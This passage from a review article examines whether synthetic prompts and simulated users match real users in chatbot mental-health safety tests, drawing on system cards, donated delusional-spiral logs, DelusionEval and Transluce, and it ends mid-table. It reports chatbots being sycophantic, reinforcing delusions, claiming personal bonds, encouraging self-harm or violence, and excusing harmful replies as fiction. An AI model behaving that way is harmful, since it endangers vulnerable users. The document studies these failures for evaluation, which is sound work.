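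Selection may have widened the gap further. People who press a feedback button may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and Anthropic implies that it chose conversations in which the older model had responded inappropriately. If Opus 4.1 wrote some of those replies, Anthropic tested it on cases chosen because it had failed them. The single-message scores in the table leave out ambiguous requests, which Anthropic put in a separate group. All three tests ran without the standing instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website, so the scores measure the models rather than the product.

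The 55-point gap therefore cannot be attributed to real users' language. To isolate the effect of that language, Anthropic would need to test real and synthetic user messages, each following both good and poor earlier replies.

Anthropic found a sharper contrast for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a simulated test, one Claude model played out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. But when they continued real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

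These results are compatible because the simulated test compares new models with an old one and gives no absolute rate, while the other measures whether a model changes the tone of a friendly conversation already under way. Anthropic did not filter this set for poor replies, so if some of the conversations contained no flattery, there was nothing in them to correct and the percentages make the models look worse than they are. But a developer with only the simulated scores would have had no reason to suspect that Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, corrects course more than three times as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic explains that it trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes more than users liked, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

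Later scores are hard to compare with these. *Section 8*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 94% on conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders, which check, among other things, whether the model refers the user to crisis help. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, which scored 86% in December, so the lower score may reflect a change in the standard rather than a worse model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. A comparison with the previous model can't show whether models that score similarly on synthetic messages still score differently on real conversations.

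### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

Anthropic's users had chosen to report the conversations it studied. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied logs provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. In a delusional spiral, the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's false or alarming ideas over time.

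The logs are far longer than any of the simulated conversations. They average about 82 messages per conversation and more than 20,000 per person, whereas conversations in SIM-VAIL ended after ten turns at most. All 19 users expressed affection for the chatbot and treated it as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same in its next three messages, and conversations continued for more than twice as long after such messages.

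More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users wrote about violence towards others (82 messages), the chatbots discouraged it in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

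These percentages describe 19 people whom the researchers found because something had gone wrong. Some came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, collects chat logs from people who have suffered some kind of AI-related psychosis. To take part, a person must have come to see the chatbot as harmful, kept the logs and been willing to hand them over. Someone who still believes what the chatbot told them is unlikely to take part. The study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show which chatbot behaviours caused the harm. But the logs show what such conversations look like, which a tester would otherwise have to imagine.

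### Replaying the logs to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the logs into a test. They cut the conversations into stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for ones that showed any of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. Eight researchers checked the candidates by hand and kept up to 50 for each behaviour. This produced 589 different conversation histories from 18 people.

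At each user message in a history, the model under test receives everything up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and writes its own reply. The researchers discard this reply after a judge scores it, and the next test goes back to the original transcript. This method avoids inventing a user, but because the user never responds to the new model, it can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the conversation down or driven the person away.

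The table gives the share of replies that showed each kind of unwanted behaviour.

| | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a personal bond | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again on the same histories. Most of this improvement could come from how they chose the histories. If a model endorses delusions in half of its replies, more or less at random, and researchers keep only those replies, the original rate is 100%, but a second run of the unchanged model would score about 50%.

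All the models tested showed less of these four behaviours than the original replies did, but selection alone would produce some of that improvement. The rerun of GPT-4o is a better baseline. Delusional content fell from 50.3% in that rerun to 15.6% with GPT-5.4, which is still a large drop.

Moore and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap between GPT-4o's two results. The people in the logs used a finished product, which may have had hidden instructions and a memory of earlier conversations, and the replay has neither. If those features made the original replies worse, the test underestimates the risk in real use.

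Progress was uneven across models and behaviours. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo (about 50%, compared with 32.3%), and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model, at 9.9%, but it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Averaging the two behaviours would hide how rarely it tries to stop users in danger.

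The results on conversation length matter most for anyone designing synthetic tests. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also estimated the effect of length separately from how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of claiming a personal bond by about 6 percentage points and of delusional content by about 4, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Sycophancy and facilitating harm did not clearly change. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and they may differ from short ones in other ways, which could explain part of the rise from 30.0% to 41.1%. But a test that stops after ten or twenty turns cannot detect any effect of hundreds of earlier messages.

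Preparing the transcripts also altered them, because software replaced names and other identifying details and the researchers then removed what it had missed. Some replacements were full names with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat and might lead a model to recognise a test. The researchers have not released the longer histories because they could not reliably anonymise them, so outsiders cannot check the finding about length on the same text. Their account of the shorter histories is inconsistent. They write in one place that the data are available online, in another that they release only the code, and in a third that reviewed excerpts are available to people who sign an agreement.

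Eighteen people are too few to represent everyone who loses touch with reality while using a chatbot, and each contributed between 3 and 99 histories. But when the researchers left out one person at a time, the main differences between models kept the same direction. The judge is another source of error, since it agreed with human annotators on 77.9% of messages.

Moore and colleagues suspect that it would be hard for simulated tests to produce conversations as individual as these. That is plausible, but they did not compare simulated conversations with real ones. Someone could do so by giving a simulator the first 20 messages of a donated chat history and comparing its continuation with what the real person wrote next.

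### Simulated users adjusted to real patterns

Transcripts from eighteen people contain their actual words but can't show how millions of others write. Companies that run chatbots have that information. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, an anonymised summary of how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, report that the companies scanned a week of chats and passed on patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic in a test, published in August 2026, of how chatbots respond to users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

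Transluce then ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 chatbot versions. That is about four conversations for each combination of user and chatbot, so the number of different users limits what the test covers, not the number of conversations. Transluce designed many of the users as difficult edge cases, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

Transluce checked its simulators and judges with human labelling, automated diagnostics and the companies' anonymised data. Comparing simulated users with real traffic goes further than asking clinicians to rate realism. But patterns in real chats can only help correct features that somebody has counted. Suppose a company reports that half of the relevant messages have fewer than ten words and half only hint at a risk. If all the hints are in the short messages, half of all real messages are short hints. A simulator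 that varies length and openness independently would match both figures, but only a quarter of its messages would be short hints. Tables that count combinations of features would solve this, but each additional feature makes the groups smaller and raises the risk of identifying someone.

The companies must also decide which chats count as mental health chats before they can summarise them. An analysis of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations, summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, concluded that the share of mental health chats depends almost entirely on the definition. The share was 0.21% under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem. Simulated users based on chats found by software would also lack any codes that the software could not read.

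The recent chatbots reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These percentages are not comparable with DelusionEval's, because DelusionEval counts single replies that continue another chatbot's conversation. But both tests show a large improvement from GPT-4o to recent OpenAI models, which makes it less likely that either result comes from a quirk of its method.

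The two tests also found a similar weakness involving fiction. Transluce reports that recent chatbots will still help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggest that the user is writing about their own, and that they occasionally help with farewell notes. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that one large Qwen model produced before its replies, and found that the model often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

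Special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also let Transluce compare consumer versions of chatbots with the versions that developers reach through a programming interface. Apart from displaying banners with crisis resources, the consumer versions were not generally safer. This helps in interpreting other tests, because most of them use the programming interface. But Ash's safeguards did reduce failures, so each product needs its own comparison.

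Transluce has published the conversations, the descriptions of its simulated users and a dataset of the usage patterns. Other researchers can therefore check whether the simulated users match the patterns, but not whether the patterns match the chats they came from.

### Messages from public datasets

A tester without a company's help can use messages that are already public. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) combined 12 public datasets of mental health text, including forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations. After removing duplicates and poor entries, they had 239,606 messages. They drew 2,046 of these at random to test five chatbots.

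Random sampling made the test set representative of its source collection, but that collection does not represent chatbot users. About a third of the original entries came from two datasets with "synthetic" in their names, and another large dataset consists of text about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled about 40% of the test messages as showing some kind of crisis, including anxiety attacks and drug withdrawal. The distribution mainly reflects which datasets people had chosen to publish, although Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that it "mirrors real-world prevalence". Suicidal thoughts and self-harm make up about 25% of the test set, compared with about 1% of Ash's conversations.

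The researchers also deleted the other speaker's replies and joined the user's messages into one. If someone hinted at a risk at first and stated it openly eight messages later, the chatbot would receive both together, so the test can't show whether it would have noticed the hint alone.

The large number of messages without a crisis also hides differences between chatbots. Overall, between 0.26% and 2.79% of each chatbot's replies were harmful. For messages about self-harm, the rate was 1.2% for GPT-5 nano, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. These results depend heavily on GPT-4o mini, which labelled the messages, scored the replies and was one of the five chatbots tested. It does not seem to have favoured its own replies, which received the lowest average score. Its labels matched those of four human experts 73.6% of the time on average, and the experts agreed only moderately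 with one another.

The set is still useful for comparing chatbots on a wide range of messages, and anyone can download it and rerun the test. But before using it as a sample of real language, a tester would need to separate the messages people wrote from those that models generated.

### Consent, coverage and control

Each of these sources has a different gap in it, and different people decide who may look at the text.

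| Source | How testers obtained it | Who is likely to be missing | Who controls the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations shared as feedback | Users pressed a button | People who never send feedback | The company |
| Donated logs | Users gave their transcripts to researchers | People who don't think the chatbot harmed them | The research team |
| Patterns in chats | Companies analysed their own users' chats | People whose chats the software did not recognise as relevant | The companies |
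| Public datasets | Researchers downloaded them | People who don't write about their distress in public | Nobody, once the data are online |

Consent is clearest for the donated logs, because the donors knew what the research was about and an ethics committee had approved it, but the logs may mention relatives and friends who did not consent. People who posted on a support forum years ago did not offer their words for testing chatbots, and may not know that anyone is using them. Aggregated patterns expose individuals least, but they omit the original wording, so a simulator has to generate its own.

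Companies have the broadest view of how people write to chatbots, but they also have a stake in how their own products score. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the patterns for a test of their own models. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies and disclosed the conditions it worked under, so readers can judge its independence. Readers cannot check, though, whether the week of chats the companies scanned was typical.

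Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a later Anthropic pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR, chose the questions. Anthropic's software analysed about 250,000 conversations for each group on the company's own systems and released only aggregate findings. Researchers could use a similar arrangement to measure how often users in distress hint at a risk instead of stating it, or how long they talk before they mention it. They would still depend on software to label the conversations correctly, and Moore and colleagues recommend caution about any proportion based on a model's labels unless people have also checked a sample by hand.

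Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers through secure repositories, along with records of borderline conversations that led to no reported harm. The borderline conversations would provide the comparison group that the 19 logs lack, so researchers could see which features of a conversation distinguish users who came to harm from users who wrote similar things and did not.

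## What the cases share, where they differ, and which checks reveal a mismatch

Researchers found some difference between synthetic and real text in nearly every case where they could compare the two. Four differences recur, though the evidence for each is much stronger for some groups than others.

| Synthetic users are... | Children | People in distress or crisis | Ordinary adults |
|---|---|---|---|
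| More uniform | Yes: a model describing pictures used fewer different words than pupils did | Yes: generated suicidal posts and therapy clients varied less | Yes: simulated patients, programmers and writers |
| More cooperative | Seen only in adult decoys, who put groomers off without ending the contact | Mostly expert opinion | Yes: simulated customers and buyers |
| More explicit | Seen in decoy chats; unknown for test prompts | Yes in imitated suicide notes; no in one simulation of general mental health chats | Yes: simulated customers gave details early |
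| Less shaped by the situation | Yes: decoys did not face the blackmail that some victims did | Yes: imitated notes had fewer particulars and instructions | Yes: simulated buyers did not lose interest |

Lack of variety is the only mismatch in language models' text that is supported by real text from all three groups. The measurements of cooperation come from shops, airlines and a matchmaking service. For distressed users, the evidence is mostly opinion. For example, experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated client overly agreeable and too grammatical.

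*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement by comparing depressed patients played by seven language models with people in recorded conversations about depression. The people wrote 18 words per message on average and the models 64 to 319, depending on the set-up. More than 40% of the people were still stuck on their problem after 16 turns, while most simulated patients had begun to reflect or change by about the third turn. At any point, 30% to 50% of the people were emotionally neutral, but hardly any simulated patients were. However, the people were acting or had been recruited online to hold these conversations, so they were also stand-ins for real patients.

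### Why simulated patients are so alike

*The Average Patient* (2026) tests whether anyone who imitates a patient falls back on a stereotype, by comparing language models with people who pretended. In a public dataset, 39 uninjured students faked an injury on a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, supposedly to win a tuition deduction, and 69 injured students answered it honestly. Among people with the same total score, the pretenders chose "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students, a gap that chance could explain. Seventeen models playing an injured student chose it at most 0.37 times as often. The models tended to report at least a little of every symptom, while both groups of students left some out.

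That dataset is small, and a questionnaire is easier to fake than a suicide note. But the pattern was similar on a nine-question depression scale that 41,714 American adults had completed. Among answer sheets with high total scores, at least 99% of those each model generated reported all eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 47% to 62% of real ones with the same totals.

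*The Average Patient* explains this by pointing out that simulated patients can differ only because their instructions differ or because the model answers partly at random. Instructions that name one of four levels of severity describe only four patients, and the models' answers were not very random. Even with longer descriptions, when the models played 400 clients with individual intake forms, only 43% to 68% of their answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people. Adding random noise made the answers as varied as real ones, but the symptoms no longer occurred together as they do in real people.

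In simulated interviews, giving the model a real person's answers to put into words worked better, restoring half to two thirds of the variation. A tester could do the same with disclosure by taking what a real user revealed at each stage of a conversation and having the model supply only the wording.

### The direction of the error

These faults bias a safety test in different directions. Cooperative simulated users make a chatbot look better, as most of the simulated customers did. Sets of extreme requests make it look worse overall, because nearly every prompt gives it a chance to fail and most real conversations do not. But blunt requests are easier to recognise, which may be one reason Claude Opus 4.1 did much better on single messages than on real conversations. The same test set can therefore exaggerate how often danger arises and understate how often a chatbot mishandles it.

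One fault can also affect two scores differently. In *The Average Patient*, an AI agent interviewed simulated patients and rated how depressed they were. It placed 42% to 61% of patients in the right severity band when their instructions contained a real person's symptoms, but only 20% to 26% when the instructions just named a severity. Some of these errors may not be the agent's, because the models playing the patients exaggerated their depression. Patients described as "mildly" depressed had a median questionnaire score of 12, above the mild band of 5 to 9. The models may have interpreted the label as a diagnosis, which usually requires a score of at least 10.

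An agent that reported every symptom for everyone would score misleadingly well on the same patients, since they had nearly all of the symptoms. Among patients with real symptom profiles, such an agent would get 81% of symptoms right, while the actual agent got 96% to 98% right. A developer who knows that simulated users are too uniform therefore still has to work out how that affects each score.

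### Six ways to look for a mismatch

The available checks need very different amounts of real data.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Real data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of realism | Implausible or contradictory messages | Differences that readers don't notice; a wrong mixture | None |
| Telling real from synthetic | Consistent differences, especially if a classifier does the sorting | Whether a difference matters for safety | Real messages from the target population |
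| Comparing distributions of behaviour | Behaviours that are missing or too common | Anything the descriptions of behaviour leave out | Hundreds or thousands of real conversations |
| Checking intended traits | Instructions that the simulator did not follow | Whether real people with those traits write that way | None |
| Review by people with lived experience | Wrong motives, wording or reactions | Experiences unlike the reviewers' own | None beyond the reviewers' memories |
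| Predictive validity | Whether a score forecasts results with real users | Why a forecast fails | Outcomes for real users |

**Expert ratings.** Raters using the form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) judge whether a simulated patient reveals information at a believable pace, and whether any hesitation or guardedness suits the topic. Each judgment concerns a single patient, so a hundred identical patients could all get full marks. Ratings can also depend on who gives them. When 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients in *SimAI*, those with up to two years' experience gave higher marks than those with more experience for how well a patient would challenge a counsellor, though the groups rated authenticity similarly.

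Experts may do better when they compare two conversations. Hoang and colleagues asked 20 professionals which of two simulated conversations was closer to how a real patient would communicate. The majority's choice matched the researchers' automatic ranking in 92% of pairs. The comparisons were fairly easy, because the two simulators were always at least four places apart in a ranking of 14. Individual professionals also agreed with one another only moderately.

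People are poor at telling real text from synthetic, as the suicide notes showed, but programs can be very good at it. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on descriptions of users' behaviour, and it distinguished real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. High accuracy shows that the two groups differ, but the difference might be trivial, such as the way a simulated user ends a conversation.

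Synthetic and real data can differ even when a classifier has trouble telling them apart. *The Average Patient* used a statistical model to generate depression questionnaires that were as varied as real ones and hard for a simple classifier to distinguish from them. But in real answers, physical symptoms such as poor sleep and tiredness tend to occur together, and the generated answers lacked this pattern. The classifier could not detect the difference because it added up evidence from each answer separately. Measuring message length and openness separately would likewise miss differences in how they occur together.

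**Comparing distributions** can show which behaviours a simulator lacks, unlike a single accuracy figure. But it only covers the behaviours somebody chose to describe. None of the six facets that Mehri and colleagues used records how openly a user states a danger, so testers of crisis conversations would need to add one that does.

**Checking intended traits.** *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) checked 26 characteristics of simulated patients with alcohol problems. Agreement with the intended profile was perfect for facts such as age and smoking status, and high for severity (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Clinicians rated the patients as fairly realistic but disagreed about how natural the language was. In VERA-MH, by contrast, simulated users often failed to show the intended level of disclosure. A model can easily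 mention that its character smokes, but guardedness has to show in everything it writes, so testers should check disclosure separately from biographical facts.

**Review by people with lived experience.** People who have been through a crisis may know about reactions that a clinician never sees. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that some people with experience of suicidal thoughts avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital. A reviewer who shares that fear might object to a simulated user who thanks the chatbot for a helpline number and says goodbye. But one person's experience is a poor guide to how common a reaction is. The studies of suicide notes tested clinicians, students and police officers, so they don't show whether people with lived experience would be better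 at spotting an imitation.

**Predictive validity** is the most direct check, but it depends on choosing a sensible outcome to predict. In the customer service study, Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the agent had done what they wanted. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A simulator that predicted the benchmark's score perfectly could still mislead a developer about what customers experienced. Whether a reply includes a helpline number is an equally doubtful measure of whether it helped a person in crisis.

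Comparing a simulator with a much simpler method also helps. When Chen and colleagues had models predict individual people's answers to a values survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple predictor, such as a table of the usual answer from people of the same age, sex, education and country. Testers could likewise check whether a simulated user predicts a chatbot's failures better than a plain list of messages does.

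### Why the mixture requires real data

Expert ratings and trait checks can identify bad prompts, but they can't show how many of each kind to keep, because the messages alone don't contain that information. If experts find every explicit message and every hint realistic, their ratings will be the same whether the set is mostly explicit messages or mostly hints.

Clinicians can estimate how common each feature is in real messages, but only from the people who reach a clinic. A language model can't supply this figure by generating more messages, because the proportions in its output reflect its instructions and training. Someone has to count real messages, but the tester need not read them, because a company can release counts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for Transluce. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, workshop participants repeatedly called for a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversations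 and give researchers access, so that no single company would hold the data. The third party could also count combinations of features and withhold counts for groups small enough to identify someone.

### Validating on a nearby group

When testers can't get messages from the target population, they may check a simulator against people who are easier to recruit, such as adults instead of teenagers. This works only if the simulator's error, the difference between simulated and real users, is about the same for both groups, even if the groups write differently. If simulated adults are explicit ten percentage points more often than real adults, the tester must assume that simulated teenagers are also explicit about ten points more often than real teenagers.

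"Past crisis for present crisis" covers two methods. People who have recovered can donate messages they wrote during the crisis. These are genuine crisis text, but they come only from people who survived, kept the messages and are willing to share them. Testers can also ask people who have recovered to write new messages from memory, which requires a much bigger assumption because they now know how the crisis ended. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards crisis and back again within a single conversation, and someone writing from memory may smooth out those changes.

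Age bands offer a partial test of the assumption. Researchers could take donated messages from people aged 18 to 21, 16 to 17 and 13 to 15, and measure the simulator's error in each group. The following percentages are invented:

| Age | Real messages that state the danger openly | Simulated messages that do | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 21 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 16 to 17 | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
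| 13 to 15 | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

A developer who had checked only the oldest group would correct the simulated figure to 50%, which is still 20 points too high for the youngest. Extending the trend from the two older groups would suggest an error of about 20 points for the youngest, which is also an underestimate. If that prediction had been accurate, the developer would have better grounds for using the simulator for twelve-year-olds, but would still have to assume that nothing changes abruptly below 13. For suicide risk, researchers could compare the error for people with passing thoughts of death, people with persistent thoughts and people with a plan to see whether it grows with severity, though the people at greatest risk would still be the hardest to include.

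*The Average Patient* found that models' answers varied less than real people's in every sample where the researchers could estimate this, including older adults in rural China entering a depression trial. But the size of the gap ranged from 1.5 to 11 times, and the models' tendency to report every symptom appeared on only some questionnaires. On a scale of physical symptoms, for example, they reported fainting less often than real people with the same total scores. Testers can therefore reasonably expect simulated answers for an untested group to vary too little, but they have no basis for applying a fixed correction.

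### Standards for benchmarks

How well test prompts match real messages is one part of construct validity, the extent to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, most of them not about safety. Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their test items.

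Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 34% stated explicitly which risks they covered. Only five addressed well-documented problems, such as distribution shift and unequal harm to vulnerable groups, that safety tests usually leave to other fields. The HELM Safety benchmark averages five tests into one overall score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that people commonly read this score as a measure of safety, which is justified only if the tests reflect a real common property.

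Better prompts would still leave some uncertainty, because results also depend on how replies are scored. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored replies to the prompts from five safety benchmarks, applying all five benchmarks' rules to each set of replies. Across 13 models, changing the scoring typically moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155, compared with 0.099). For one set of prompts, 97% of replies counted as unsafe under one benchmark's rules, and about 12% of the same replies did under another's. The prompts were general harmful requests and the pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, so the relative effects of scoring and prompts could be different for vulnerable users. But a team that works only on making its prompts realistic, without checking its scoring, may be neglecting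 the larger source of error.

*What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's 2026 guidance for researchers who evaluate how chatbots affect users' wellbeing, calls simulated users "useful but imperfect". It asks evaluators to state explicitly how simulated behaviour may differ from real use and, where possible, to validate it against real usage patterns. It also warns against choosing scenarios for shock value and against testing a model through its programming interface to make claims about a consumer chatbot. The guidance says evaluators should count needless refusals as well as harmful replies, and include regional slang and coded terms.

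As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for single-message tests and 100 for complex conversations. Several of the children's benchmarks fall short of the first figure. The guidance doesn't specify how close a simulation must be to real use, and its qualifier "where possible" can excuse most outside researchers, who have no access to real usage. Anthropic asks for clinical and subject-matter experts but does not mention people with lived experience, whom participants in the Partnership on AI workshop wanted at the centre of future work. The company has an interest in how others test its products, though it says the researchers it funds will work independently and publish their evaluations openly.

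### What synthetic prompts do better

Real conversations are a poor source of examples of rare dangers. If a particular kind of crisis arises in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 20,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none. A tester can write fifty examples of that crisis in a day. Before a product launches, there are no real conversations with it, so waiting for a representative sample would expose its first users to failures that nobody had tested for.

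Synthetic prompts also let a tester change one thing at a time, as Lalwani and Salam did with the chatbot's instructions and the KIDBench team did with signs that the user is a child. Testers can replay real transcripts too, but a transcript altered to add an age or remove a hint becomes a rewritten prompt. A fixed set of prompts can show whether an update has made a chatbot worse, even if nobody knows how common those prompts are in real use.

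Synthetic prompts have an ethical advantage because no vulnerable person receives the chatbot's reply or gives up private messages. A team can also publish the prompts in full so that other researchers can check them for mistakes. The researchers who studied Ash could not publish their users' conversations in full. Published prompts may end up in the training data of later models, so a careful team would keep some unpublished.

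Even a simulator with known faults can reduce the amount of testing that requires real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing chatbots broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases. If the two tests rank the chatbots differently, the developer knows not to trust the simulated one. For suicidal users, developers could replay donated conversations instead of running the smaller test live.

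## What a score on synthetic prompts allows one to claim

A developer who reports that a chatbot failed on 3% of test messages has measured how it handles those messages. The failure rate among real users may be higher or lower, depending on how their messages differ from the test messages and which messages the chatbot handles badly.

### From the test to real users

Let f(x) be the probability that the chatbot responds unsafely to message x. P(x) is how often that message occurs among real users, and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. The failure rates in real use and in the test are

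R_P = sum over messages of P(x) × f(x)

R_Q = sum over messages of Q(x) × f(x)

Subtracting one from the other gives

R_P − R_Q = sum over messages of [P(x) − Q(x)] × f(x)

Since f(x) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore largest if the chatbot always fails on messages that are more common in real use than in the test, and never fails on any others. It then equals the total variation distance between P and Q:

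D = ½ × sum over messages of |P(x) − Q(x)|

The same argument holds with P and Q swapped, so |R_P − R_Q| is at most D. The distance D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no message can occur in both.

Suppose 70% of test messages state a risk explicitly, 25% hint at it and 5% use coded language, while the real shares are 20%, 50% and 30%. If test and real messages of each kind are otherwise alike, D is half the sum of the differences between these shares, or (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.50. A chatbot that fails on 2.95% of test messages could then fail on up to 52.95% of real ones.

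This reasoning assumes that f(x) is the same in the test and in real use, which requires the same product, safeguards and definition of "unsafe" in both. The comparison between Ash's test scores and its real conversations did not meet this condition. The "message" x must also include everything that affects whether a reply is safe, such as earlier messages and relevant facts about the user.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar inequality to predict how a classifier trained on one kind of data will do on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) adds a term for cases where the same input has a different correct answer in the two settings, as when a question about fasting comes from someone with an eating disorder. The inequality in that paper also uses a distance of 2D, but *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves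 Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) shows that D is enough, because an error rate can't be negative.

### What a classifier can prove about the distance

Testers have to work from samples because they can't list every message that users might send. A classifier trained to tell real messages from synthetic ones can give a lower bound on D. If it labels a share t of real messages and a share u of synthetic messages as real, then D is at least t − u, because D is the largest value of t − u that any classifier could achieve.

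Balanced accuracy, a, is the average of the classifier's accuracy on real messages (t) and on synthetic ones (1 − u), so t − u = 2a − 1. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) uses this relation to calculate minimum distances that allow for sampling error. The 78% accuracy reported for suicide notes would imply a distance of at least 0.56 if it held for new notes.

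The distance limits how much the failure rates can differ, and a large distance only means that the limit is too loose to be useful. A distance of 0.56 does not mean that failure rates differ by 56 percentage points, because the classifier may be relying on differences that don't affect safety.

Conversely, a classifier's failure to separate the two sets does not prove that they are close, because a better classifier might succeed. Michel and Näf generated two sets of artificial data that were identical except that 1% of one set came from a different cluster. With 10,000 points from each set, a standard classifier did no better than guessing. When they raised the confidence required to label a point as belonging to the altered set, the difference became clear, with 75 points from that set and 13 from the other receiving the label.

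Such a small difference can matter a great deal in a safety test. Only about 1% of Ash's conversations were risky, so a classifier could miss a difference that affects every risky conversation, and those are the ones the test is supposed to represent.

Ben-David and colleagues explain that nobody can accurately estimate this distance between two distributions from a finite sample, however large, without making assumptions about the distributions. They propose counting only the differences that a limited class of classifiers could detect, which researchers can estimate. A tester applying this to a chatbot would have to assume that the chatbot's failures follow a pattern simple enough for those classifiers to capture.

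### The exact worst case

The limit based on D doesn't take into account how well the chatbot did on the test. If the chatbot rarely failed there, it can't be failing on most of the messages that are common in the test. Using this fact gives a tighter limit.

If a chatbot fails on a share R_Q of test messages and a share R_P of real users' messages, the highest possible value of R_P is the true-positive rate of the best possible classifier with a false-positive rate of R_Q. A true positive is a real message labelled as real, and a false positive is a test message labelled as real. The chatbot's failures pick out a set of messages, just as a classifier does. For a given share of test messages, no set can contain a larger share of real messages than the one the best classifier picks. Siry and colleagues prove an equivalent result.

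In the example, coded messages are six times as common in real use as in the test, so the worst case is that all the failures were on coded messages. The chatbot would then have failed on 59% of the coded test messages (2.95 ÷ 5), and its failure rate among real users would be 17.7% (59% of 30%). In the best case, all the failures were on explicit messages, and the real rate would be 0.84%. This range is wide, but far narrower than under the first limit.

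Even a perfect score does not rule out failures in real use. If 2% of real messages are in private codes that could never occur in the test, a chatbot that handles every possible test message safely could still fail on that 2%.

In practice, nobody has the best possible classifier, and an ordinary one can give only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

### Correcting for the wrong mixture

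A tester who knows how often the chatbot fails on each kind of message can replace this range with an estimate. The following failure rates are invented:

| Kind of message | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of real messages |
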